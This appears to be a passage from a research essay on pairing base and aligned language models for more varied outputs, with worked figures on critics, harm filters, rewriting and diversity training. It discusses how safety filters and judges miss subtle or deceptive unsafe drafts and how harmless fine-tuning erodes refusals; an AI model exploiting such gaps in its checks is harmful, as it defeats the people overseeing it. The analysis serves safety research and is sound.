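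When the check is imperfect, the success rate on a single try matters much more than pass@k. Suppose that 5% of a base model's plans would work and 50% of an aligned model's would, and that a critic approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved, per 1,000 drafts | 45 | 450 |
| Bad plans approved, per 1,000 drafts | 95 | 50 |
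| Share of approved plans that work | 32% | 90% |

Drawing more drafts doesn't make the approved plans more reliable, because good and bad approvals increase at the same rate. For the base model's approved plans to be as reliable as the aligned model's, the critic would have to approve only about one in 190 bad plans, instead of one in ten. With a perfect check, the base model's pass@100 would be over 99%, so the low quality of its typical draft would hardly matter.

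Breaking a plan into small steps, as Drexler recommends, makes it possible to check for some of its faults along the way. If a supplier misses the first delivery, the system can revise the plan before ordering the rest. This doesn't help when the early steps go well and the damage comes at the end. For such plans, using a base model to suggest possibilities for people to consider is safer than making it one stage in an automatic process.

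Drexler's essay contains no experiments, and none of the mathematics and programming studies had a base model propose plans that people or machines then carried out in the world. Travel planning would be an easy place to start. A base model and an aligned model could each write 100 itineraries for the same budget and dates, the same critic could select ten from each set, and people could check every connection, price and opening time. The errors the critic missed would give an estimate of its false approval rate, which determines whether the base model's extra variety is usable.

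## Unsafe drafts and what the second model lets through

A critic that approves one bad plan in ten is a much bigger problem when some of the bad plans could hurt people than when they are only disappointing. The argument for combining the models assumes that the aligned model removes both incoherent and unsafe drafts, but researchers have tested these two abilities very unevenly. They have measured how well filters and rewriters deal with incoherent text. For unsafe text, they have mostly measured how often a model refuses harmful requests, and refusing is a different skill from spotting harm in another model's draft.

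### Four kinds of bad draft

A base model's answer to a request for a summer trip can go wrong in four ways:

- It can be incoherent, like the string "summer summer cheap flights US hotel 2014".
- It can be openly harmful, like the advice to climb a fence and swim in a flooded quarry.
- It can be harmful in a way that only someone who knows the subject would notice. A plan to scuba dive on Saturday morning and fly home that afternoon sounds pleasant, but flying soon after a dive can cause decompression sickness.
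- It can be a sound-looking plan with a harmful aim, such as a well-priced group tour of Acadia that requires a deposit by bank transfer to a company that doesn't exist.

| Fault | Filter | Rewriter | Token-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Rejects most of it, and some odd but good drafts | Repairs it if the idea is still readable | Prevents much of it |
| Openly harmful | Rejects most of it, if harm is one of the criteria | May refuse, soften it or leave it alone | Depends on the rule for switching models |
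| Harmful to an expert's eye | Needs a judge with the right knowledge | May correct the error, with the same knowledge | Seldom, unless the aligned model adds a warning |
| Sound-looking, harmful aim | Needs facts from outside the text | Likely to polish it | Unlikely |

Only the first row rests on experiments with combined systems. The others follow from what each design lets the aligned model see.

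A judge can catch the diving plan if it has learned about decompression sickness or has a reference to check against. Ericsson's engineers used technical documents as the reference and kept only the repair advice those documents supported. The judge has to look up the fake tour to catch it, because nothing in its text is obviously false.

### How often base models write harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a test for base models by turning existing collections of harmful requests into openings of texts for the model to continue. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web data wrote a harmful continuation for 44% of them. After instruction tuning in which about a tenth of the examples were refusals, the model complied with almost none of the requests in four standard collections. The two tests use different prompts, so the comparison is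 loose, but the gap is too wide for the difference in prompts to explain it.

Other base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. According to *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 plainly harmful requests, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. Further training raised all three rates.

These figures don't show how often drafts are unsafe in ordinary use, because the prompts invited harm and everyday requests seldom do. A base model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may also reply with junk or another question rather than help. Builders of a combined system would learn more from reading a few hundred drafts written for their own prompts.

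Further training can weaken safety that a developer adds late. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their finished assistants on harmless school mathematics problems and then repeated the harmful requests. The assistant built on ordinary web data complied with 38.8% of them. (They describe its earlier rate as near zero but also write that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled it, so the earlier rate was probably closer to 10%.) Anyone who fine-tunes an aligned model to work as a filter or rewriter should then retest how it handles harmful text.

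### Removing harmful text before training

A developer can also try to make the drafts safer by removing harmful text from the pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content, sensitive personal information, and duplicates, which encourage memorization. The developer plans to add detection of individual harms later. Data filtered this way could still contain many scams and a lot of bad diving advice.

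Automatic filters for web text also make mistakes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier for harmful web pages that reached an F1 score of 85% on its own test set, which another automated tool had labeled. If the classifier wrongly keeps as many pages as it wrongly removes, it leaves about 15% of the harmful pages in the data, and about 15% of the pages it removes are harmless.

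A perfect filter might not solve the problem either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on collections with no unsafe images, and they still produced unsafe images at a rate of 9.6% in one setup and 23.1% in another. The paper attributes this to the generators' ability to combine individually safe images into unsafe scenes. Language models can do the same with text. For example, a model trained on harmless pages about swimming holes and disused quarries can combine the two and suggest swimming in a quarry, which is dangerous.

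Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful data, without other measures, can make a model less safe. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7B models on different versions of the data. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after instruction tuning and the extra mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
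| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Adding pages scored 1 to 3, rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Adding dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Adding educational texts about why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags, with a search method that avoids them | about 8% |

They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The results in the table are for aligned models, so they are only indirect evidence about a base model's drafts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested base models directly. Its four models saw only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, and any remaining pretraining included the rewritten pages and refusals. Under ordinary sampling, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest,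 and the one trained entirely on safe text was the least safe.

The two studies share most of their researchers, their data and their model size, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. Still, people building a combined system shouldn't assume that a base model advertised as trained on filtered data will write safer drafts.

Filtering training data seems to work differently for specialist knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats durably lacked that knowledge, even when people tried to tamper with them. It did not find the same durable protection against toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. This may be because a model can't easily supply technical facts it never read, but needs no special facts to insult someone. Such filtering helps combined systems because it covers a danger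 that a judge without expertise would miss. It wouldn't help with the diving plan, which goes wrong through ignorance, and a model that had read fewer accident reports might make that mistake more often.

Safer pretraining may also make a base model's drafts less varied. Maini and colleagues used pretraining data that included over 100 billion tokens of harmful web text rewritten by a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. To keep the rewrites varied, they used 12 prompts with formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, but they did not measure whether the trained model's outputs were less varied. Model-written text tends to narrow what a base model learns, so the safest base model may not be the best source of unusual drafts.

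### Whose writing the base model continues

The rate of unsafe drafts depends heavily on the prompt, because a prompt is evidence about who is writing. If a stands for a kind of author, the probability that text y follows prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) P(y | a, x),

where the sum runs over all kinds of author and P(a | x) is the chance that an author of kind a wrote the prompt. The network doesn't store a list of authors, but a good predictor of web text has to behave roughly as if it did.

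Suppose swindlers write 2% of the tour advertisements on the web. If a prompt opens with a neutral description that swindlers and honest firms use equally often, about 2% of the drafts will continue as a swindle. If it opens with an offer that swindlers make 20 times as often, the share of swindles rises to (0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98), or 29%. The model writes these swindles without being asked to and without any aim to defraud, because it produces the kind of text that tends to follow such an opening.

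A base model's predictions also depend on the words it has already written. Once a draft contains a sentence typical of a swindler, the model is more likely to continue as a swindler would. A harmful aim can therefore run through a whole draft, but a new draft from the same prompt starts with the same chance of being harmful as the first one did.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines the dangers of treating language models as predictors. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that a model will predict the output of other AI systems, possibly malicious ones, without its users noticing. They recommend prompts that make human authors the more likely source.

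The refusal rates of recent base models fit this account. A model trained only to predict text should refuse requests only if its training text contains refusals, and many of those refusals probably came from chatbots or from examples that developers added for safety. Maini and colleagues added such examples by turning harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker politely declines. They varied the speakers' names and occupations so that refusing would not depend on the word "Assistant". These dialogues made the models comply less often.

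So base models pick up the habits of particular authors in their data, including AI authors. Refusing is a harmless habit, however, and none of these experiments tested whether base models imitate authors who deceive. Drexler's examples of models playing characters who threaten their enemies come closer, but threats are easier to spot than deception.

Deceptive authors are a harder problem because they try to write what an honest person would write. If an honest firm and a swindler are equally likely to write a given tour advertisement, a judge with only the text can do no better than guess from the overall frequency of swindles. A more capable judge would face the same limit, but searching for the company's name would remove it.

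### What a good filter still passes

Suppose a base model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are unsafe. A filter catches 96% of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones.

| | Drafts written | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Safe | 950 | 95 | 855 |

The filter has cut the unsafe share of drafts from 5% to 0.23% (2 in 857). A user who reads 100 accepted drafts has a 1 − (1 − 2/857)^100, or about 21%, chance of seeing at least one unsafe draft. Without the filter, the chance would be over 99%.

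Whether 21% is acceptable depends on how often the aligned model writes unsafe answers on its own. If it wrote one in 1,000, the same user would face a risk of about 10%. To match that, the filter would have to catch 98.3% of the unsafe drafts. A better prompt can lower the risk further. If it cut the unsafe drafts from 50 to 10 in every 1,000, the user's risk would fall to about 4% with the original filter.

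The 21% figure depends on the 100 drafts being independent, which is reasonable when the system samples each one separately from the same prompt. The 96% figure depends on the stronger assumption that a draft's chance of getting through isn't affected by what is wrong with it or by the drafter's own mistakes. Analysts assume this because they would otherwise need to know how much the two models' errors overlap, which is rarely measured.

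The two models' mistakes are likely to overlap, since an aligned model learned most of its facts from the same text as its base model. If that text seldom mentioned the danger of flying soon after a scuba dive, the base model would be more likely to suggest such a flight and the aligned model more likely to approve it. A judge from another developer may help, but it was probably pretrained on much of the same web text.

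The filter's catch rate also varies by kind of harm, which a single figure doesn't show. In the next table, the filter catches all openly harmful drafts, 87.5% of drafts whose harm takes expertise to see, and half of the plans that look sound but have a harmful aim. Its average catch rate on general travel requests is 96%. The last two columns show how the same filter does on requests about diving and mountaineering, where mistakes are subtler.

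| Kind of unsafe draft | General requests: written | General requests: passed | Specialist requests: written | Specialist requests: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful to an expert's eye | 8 | 1 | 30 | 3.75 |
| Sound-looking, harmful aim | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 2 | 50 | 8.75 |

The filter now catches only 82.5% of the unsafe drafts, and the user's risk over 100 accepted drafts rises from 21% to 64%, even though the filter itself hasn't changed. It would have scored perfectly on a test of openly harmful text in both cases.

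A second filter helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. Maini and colleagues scored each web page with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and used the higher score to miss as little harm as possible. If two filters each miss 4% of unsafe drafts and their misses are unrelated, only 0.16% get past both, and the user's risk falls to about 1%. If the second filter misses the same drafts as the first, both unsafe drafts remain, and the risk rises slightly, to 23%, because the second filter also rejects another 10% of the safe drafts.

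The drafts that pass are also likely to be well written. Incoherent text can rarely hurt anyone, so unsafe drafts tend to be readable, while many safe drafts from a base model are junk. Suppose half of the 50 unsafe drafts are coherent but only a fifth of the safe ones are. A filter that judges only quality, keeping 90% of coherent drafts and 5% of the rest, passes about 24 unsafe drafts and 209 safe ones. The unsafe share doubles from 5% to 10%. Quantilization's bound on expected harm allows this increase, because it limits how much selection can raise the probability of a dangerous draft but does not guarantee that selection will lower it.

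If one judge gives each draft a single overall score, a well-written draft can score high even if its idea is dangerous. A system therefore needs a check for harm that is separate from its check for quality.

### Whether rewriting removes the harm

What the second model lets through depends mostly on its instructions. BARE's rewriting prompt for mathematics has the aligned model correct errors but keep the theme, and contains nothing about harm. If the model followed these instructions on a harmful draft, it would keep the draft's aim and improve its execution. For example, it might fix an arithmetic mistake that would have made a plan fail.

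An aligned model might refuse to edit an unsafe draft. BARE keeps every rewrite, so the refusal could end up in the data as if it were a finished example.

One of BARE's tasks gives indirect evidence that rewriting keeps an unwelcome theme. To train a spam detector, Zhu and colleagues had the Llama 3.1 70B base model write equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, then had an aligned model rewrite them. GPT-4o failed to pick out the model-written email among real ones in 74.5% of tests before rewriting, 82% after rewriting by the aligned Llama model and 88.5% after rewriting by GPT-4o. A detector trained on GPT-4o's rewrites reached an F1 score of 0.846 on real emails, which would be unlikely if the rewriting had turned the spam into ordinary mail.

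The aligned models evidently rewrote the drafts convincingly without removing what made them spam. This was the right outcome for a spam detector, which needs realistic examples. But spam is a mild harm, and an aligned model might treat a more dangerous draft differently.

A rewriter can also be instructed to change a text's purpose. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful web pages to explain the harm. In their example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The conversation keeps most of the historical facts.

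Even so, they turned pages scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, because they thought rephrasing could not cover the most toxic content. A combined system could similarly discard severely harmful drafts and rewrite only mildly harmful ones, with instructions that mention harm. It should check drafts before rewriting them, because rewriting can remove the crude wording that makes a harmful draft easier to detect. A second check afterwards would catch errors that the rewriter introduced.

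### Harm in a text that two models write together

Token-level mixing leaves no finished draft to check, so its safety depends on the rule for switching models. All but one of the main rules that Wang and colleagues tested are based on the base model's uncertainty, on punctuation or on function words. The remaining rule has another model judge whether the base model's continuation is reasonable and meaningful, but none of the rules checks for harm.

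With the probability rule, the base model writes where it is least certain, which is often where the answer gets its content. After the aligned model opens with "Try", the base model could supply "the flooded quarry", and the aligned model would then write the punctuation and much of the rest of the sentence. It might add a warning or make the dangerous suggestion read smoothly.

Having the aligned model write the first token gives some protection, because it can begin a refusal. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the effects of alignment are often confined to the first few tokens of a response. If so, having the aligned model write the opening matters more for safety than the opening's length suggests, but BACo guarantees it only the first token.

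Conformative decoding is stricter because it samples only from words that are likely under the aligned model. But individually likely words can still form a harmful suggestion, just as parts of harmless images can be combined into an unsafe picture.

The search method in the last row of Maini and colleagues' table shows how a base model's own predictions could provide an explicit check for harm, without a second model. During pretraining, they inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the tag in such text. When the model writes, the program keeps several candidate texts. At each step it extends them, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and keeps the most probable texts from the rest.

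Models that saw the tags throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% for models that saw them only during instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activations of models that had seen the tags from the start. The search made those models refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

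In its current form, this method is deterministic, so it can't produce varied text from the same prompt. A system could instead sample drafts in the ordinary way and discard any in which the tag becomes likely, though neither group tried this. That would keep the variety but require more drafts and a base model trained with the tags.

### What the builders of these systems tested

Wang and colleagues recommend content filtering and state that BACo is meant for open-ended writing, not for high-stakes or safety-critical uses.

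That warning is sensible, but their experiments don't measure the risk. Their automatic measures cover only diversity and quality. They told the student judges to rate quality by fluency, relevance and substance, in that order, so a fluent and relevant answer with dangerous advice could have earned a 5. Perplexity under the aligned model can't separate harmful text from text that is merely unusual.

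Zhu and colleagues report no test for harmful content in BARE's output either. This is less worrying for school mathematics than for emails or newsgroup posts, where a base model is more likely to reproduce abuse or fraud. A model trained on 1,000 such texts could repeat their faults, and a developer who measured only its accuracy might not notice.

Researchers could test this premise by giving the same prompts to the base model, the aligned model and the combined system, then having people review the outputs in random order and mark the unsafe ones. The reviewers should include people who know the subject, because lay readers would approve the diving plan. The sample has to be large. At the 0.23% rate in the filter example, reviewers would need to read about 1,280 accepted drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one unsafe text. If they read 300 and found none, the true rate could still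 be as high as 1%.

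## Getting the same variety from an aligned model alone

Most comparisons in which aligned models seem to lack variety sample one answer at a time with an ordinary prompt. A combined system also has to beat an aligned model prompted carefully or trained further for variety, since either option needs only one model at generation time.

### Asking for several answers in one reply

The easiest change is to ask for ten destinations instead of one, since aligned models tend to avoid repeats within a list.

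Suppose an aligned model asked for one destination gives Yellowstone 90% of the time, Acadia 6%, Yosemite 3% and Marfa 1%. Two separate answers include Marfa 2% of the time. If the model instead writes a list of two without repeats, the other three places share the remaining 10% after Yellowstone, so Marfa has a one-in-ten chance of coming second. Overall, the list includes Marfa about 10% of the time. A list can include the dominant answer only once, so it helps most when the model's answers are most concentrated on one choice.

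The gain is confined to one reply, however, because the model may write the same ten places for everyone.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the model give a probability for each response in the list. According to VentureBeat, the prompt needs only one extra sentence: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A program can then draw one response from the list using those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute mode collapse to typicality bias, the systematic tendency of people who judge answers for preference training to favor familiar text. In creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

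The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they need not match the probabilities it computes. In the trip example, accurate numbers would produce little variety, because the program would draw Yellowstone nine times out of ten. The method needs flatter numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with a list of five coffee jokes, the first two with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25.

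It is therefore unclear how much the probabilities add to the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on questions with many correct answers. The table shows coverage, roughly the share of a question's correct answers that the model found, when it could give up to 50 or 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B, 50 answers | Llama 8B, 100 answers | GPT-4o, 50 answers | GPT-4o, 100 answers |
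|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for all the answers | 88.6% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 93.8% | 84.3% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 79.2% | 89.3% | 68.6% | 77.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o, and the original prompt did worst with both models. These questions have answers that a model can list, so the result doesn't carry over directly to poems or stories, where Zhang, Yu and colleagues report their gains. Still, it means that other methods should be compared with a plain request for many answers.

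Two other prompting methods change what the model reads before it answers. In sequential prompting, a program shows the model its earlier answers and asks for a different one. This extends the effect of a list across many replies, but the model has more to read each time. To write 1,000 math word problems of 150 tokens each, a model that sees all its earlier problems reads about 75 million tokens to produce 150,000. In persona prompting, the program tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retired nurse or a chess coach. The variety then depends on the list of personas supplied.

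### Prompted GPT-4o against a base model

Zhu and colleagues, who developed BARE, tried these prompts on GPT-4o and compared the results with unedited drafts from the 70B Llama 3.1 base model. They chose GPT-4o because the Llama models often went off track under such prompts. They measured variety by mean cosine similarity, where a lower value means more variety.

| Source of the texts | Emails | School mathematics |
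|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate requests | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o, shown its earlier answers | 0.511 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o, several answers in one reply | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o, different examples in each prompt | 0.511 | 0.463 |
| Llama base model | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting is not enough to match a base model. That seems too strong for list prompts, which closed 94% of the gap between GPT-4o and the base model on emails and 70% on mathematics. Persona prompts did not help on emails. They beat the base model on mathematics, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to surface details such as names and settings.

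They then trained small models on 1,000 texts from each source. The last row is BARE, with the 8B Llama base model drafting and GPT-4o rewriting.

| Training data | Wikipedia questions | Medical questions | School mathematics | Code-output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate requests | 40% | 71% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, shown its earlier answers | 50% | 67% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, several answers in one reply | 50% | 67% | 25% | 21% |
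| GPT-4o, personas | 52% | 62% | 24% | 21% |
| BARE | 57% | 79% | 33% | 27% |

BARE did best on all four tasks, although the paper's appendix gives its medical result as 72%, which would cut its lead over separate requests to one point. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o rewrote every BARE draft but none of the prompted texts. In the drafter experiment, GPT-4o's rewrites of ordinary aligned Llama drafts gave 30.8% in mathematics, better than any prompting method here and only two points below this version of BARE. Unedited drafts from the larger base model gave 22.4%, slightly below GPT-4o's lists and personas. So most of BARE's eight-point lead over lists in mathematics may come from the rewriting. A fair test of the fifth premise would also have GPT-4o rewrite its own list or persona drafts, which Zhu and colleagues did not do.

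They tested the simplest alternative, a higher temperature. Raising the aligned 8B Llama model's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 on the code task lowered similarity from 0.450 to 0.365, well below the 0.468 of the 8B base model's drafts. But the model trained on the results did no better, with accuracy going from 22.9% to 20.1%. GPT-4o also picked out the generated examples more easily at the higher temperature, which suggests that much of the added variety was in bad examples.

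### A hundred examples in place of a base model

All of those tests gave the generating model three real examples. For school mathematics, Zhu and colleagues also tested the 70B Llama models with pools of 3 to 3,000 real examples. Each prompt contained three examples drawn at random from the pool, and the models still generated 1,000 problems.

Accuracy after training on the aligned model's problems rose from 17.8% with three examples to 28.4% at the next size, and then into the low thirties. Accuracy with BARE stayed between 29.8% and 36.8% with no clear trend. Zhu and colleagues say the two methods meet at around 100 examples, and both reached 33.4% at 3,000.

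The aligned model's variety seems to have come from the prompts. With a pool of three example problems, every prompt contains the same three, while a pool of 100 allows 161,700 different sets of three. But mixing the examples did not make GPT-4o's problems less similar (the similarity score was 0.463, against 0.427 with fixed examples). The two results come from different models, but together they are another reason not to treat a similarity score as a measure of useful training data.

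For a task like this, a base model is worth using mainly when examples are scarce. If a teacher needs five minutes to write a word problem, 100 of them take a little over eight hours, which is manageable for many projects. Zhu and colleagues cite clinical research as a field where large collections are hard to get, and a developer in that field might have only a handful of usable cases.

Zhu and colleagues left open how this threshold scales. The 100 examples were 10% of the 1,000 generated problems. If the aligned model needs a fixed number of examples, 100 would also be enough for a million problems, but if it needs a fixed share, a million problems would take 100,000 examples, and a base model would become valuable again. When they generated 10,000 texts from three examples with the 8B models, BARE still beat the aligned model by 23.3% to 18.1% on code, but only by 65.8% to 64.5% on the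 medical questions.

### Prompts for stories

Adding examples works less well for requests like "write me a story", where the person asking has no collection of examples to draw from. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested how far prompts alone can widen the range of stories. They used base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Every story began "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled eight features of each story with one word each, including the location, genre and main character's name. The diversity score is the entropy of those labels, averaged over the features.

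The aligned models wrote stories under three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a request to brainstorm ideas before writing, and a request for several different stories in one conversation. Asking for several stories usually raised diversity, but the base models' stories were still much more diverse under every prompt. In both families, larger base models were more diverse than smaller ones, while larger aligned models were generally less diverse. The exception was that the aligned Llama models had about the same diversity across sizes when asked for several stories in one conversation.

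This is the best evidence here that prompting can't replace a base model for creative work. But the entropy score doesn't measure quality, so some of the base models' lead could come from stories nobody would keep.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also train an aligned model to vary its answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Darling. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. Darling multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the group's other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier.

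Suppose six of the eight answers in a group are Yellowstone, one is Acadia and one is Marfa, with quality scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. Each Yellowstone answer differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 2/7, or 0.29. Acadia gets 1 and Marfa 0.5. The group's average is 0.40, so training makes Marfa more likely and Yellowstone less likely, although Yellowstone has twice the quality score.

Under Darling, an answer with quality r and share p receives a reward of about r(1 − p) over a long run. If there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, training settles where all surviving answers receive the same reward. If Yellowstone and Acadia score 1 and Marfa scores 0.8, the first two end up with about 38.5% each and Marfa with 23%. Rewarding quality alone would eliminate Marfa. But if Marfa scores only 0.5, it disappears under Darling too. With ten answers that all score 1, any other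 answer that scores below 0.9 disappears. Darling keeps good answers from crowding each other out, but an unusual answer still has to score close to the best to survive.

Li and colleagues trained aligned Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows the average number of distinct meanings on NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following.

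| Model | 8B, distinct meanings | 8B, win rate | 70B, distinct meanings | 70B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Trained on quality alone (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

At 8B, Darling mostly preserved the aligned model's variety, while ordinary training removed more than half of it. At 70B, Darling added variety. These comparisons include no base model, so they don't show how much of a base model's variety Darling recovers. In a separate test on competition mathematics, starting from Qwen3 base models, Li and colleagues report that Darling scored higher than GRPO both on one try and across many tries.

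*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one model to play several numbered roles. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "You are role 3", and six roles each answer the same request. Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. The distance reward counts only if the answer passes a quality bar, set from five answers the original model gave to the same prompt. As with a threshold filter, any answer above the bar earns the full distance reward, so an odd answer doesn't have to match the best one on quality. Without a role number, the model answers in its usual way.

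On an aligned Qwen3 8B model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.164 to 0.419 over four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing. Two versions of Darling reached 0.312 and 0.229. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The trained model was 77% more diverse than the original model with the same role numbers in its prompt, so training accounted for most of the increase in diversity.

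The gains were uneven. On a task that asks for the abstract of a plausible future paper, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. With reasoning turned on, average distance rose from 0.174 to 0.695, but quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The printed examples also show repetition that embedding distance can miss. When asked to name a well-received book, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles gave six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. *Forty Shades of Blue* calls its starting models "base" models, but the Qwen one had already been instruction-tuned, so this is not a comparison with a base model in the sense used here.

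*PRISM* (October 2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on demand. It reports that the model keeps this variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

### Keeping the pretraining distribution

Two other methods try to preserve what the base model learned. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as producing one person's survey responses, random draws from a distribution or poems in a set form. Each training example has a description of the task followed by many outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. Only the description precedes the first output, so the model does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. Later outputs teach it to adjust to the earlier ones.

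Sorensen and colleagues compared models trained with their method to base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on held-out tasks. On multiple-choice data, the trained models gave higher probability to the true answers in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text data, they matched the base models in 28 comparisons, beat them in four and lost in one. Ordinary aligned models did worse than their base models in 117 of 144 free-text comparisons and better in two.

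Those figures measure how well a model adapts to examples, which is only part of breadth. Sorensen and colleagues also had each model write 100 answers to each of 22 prompts whose answers a program can check, then counted the distinct valid ones. This count, which they call yield, is close to the definition of breadth used here, but it compares exact text, so a rewording counts as a new answer. They report that their models often cover more of the possible answers than base models do. But they train without chat data, so their models are closer to better-behaved base models than to assistants.

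Springer and colleagues attack the problem earlier, during pretraining. They separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If z stands for the content of an answer, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible content. R is the model's spread over contents and Q is its way of writing up each one. Ordinary instruction tuning changes both. Their method, annotation-anchored training, aims to change only Q.

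1. During pretraining, another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During instruction tuning, each answer comes with its own tags, but the program ignores errors on the tags, so the model's habits in choosing them stay much as pretraining left them.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes tags first and then an answer that fits them.

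On the story test, base models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters had diversity scores of 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered these to 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88, while the annotated models scored 7.87, 7.67 and 8.30. The method therefore recovered 73%, 56% and about 85% of the lost diversity, and Springer and colleagues highlight the last figure. At every size, the annotated models' accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about a point and a half of that of the ordinary instruction-tuned models.

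Springer and colleagues also tested whether narrow training data causes the collapse, which Karouzos and colleagues had suspected but not isolated. They instruction-tuned 2.5B models on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The ordinary models wrote about fewer topics when their training data covered fewer, while the annotated models changed much less. So some of the loss of variety comes from the examples a developer chooses, and choosing more varied ones could reduce it.

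The annotated models are small, which weakens their writing. In one printed story, the crime rate soars and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field" follows. The method also depends on tags in the pretraining data. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during instruction tuning, diversity stayed close to the ordinary level.

Their design divides the work much as a two-model system does, with the tags serving as a very short draft. A combined system could do the same by having a base model write a line of tags and an aligned model write the whole story from them. The aligned model would never see the base model's bad prose, and generating 20 tokens of tags takes far less compute than generating a full draft. But an existing base model hasn't been trained to write tags, so it would need examples in its prompt.

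### Access, cost and safety

None of the main baselines in the four training papers pairs a base model with an aligned one. The table compares the routes on the points the evidence covers.

| Route | What a user needs | Generation per finished answer | Safety training | Breadth compared with a base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers in one reply | Any chat service | One answer's worth of text | Unchanged | Nearly equal on emails, well behind on stories |
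| Darling, MoDA | Weights that the user can train | One answer | Present at the start, may weaken | Not compared |
| Spectrum Tuning | Base model's weights | One answer | Little beyond the base model's own | Equal or better on most tests |
| Annotation-anchored training | Control of pretraining | One answer plus tags | Possible to add | 56% to 85% of the lost story diversity recovered |
| Base drafts, aligned rewrites | Base model's weights and an aligned model | A draft and a rewrite | Depends on the rewriter and its instructions | Close to the drafts on some tasks, well short on others |

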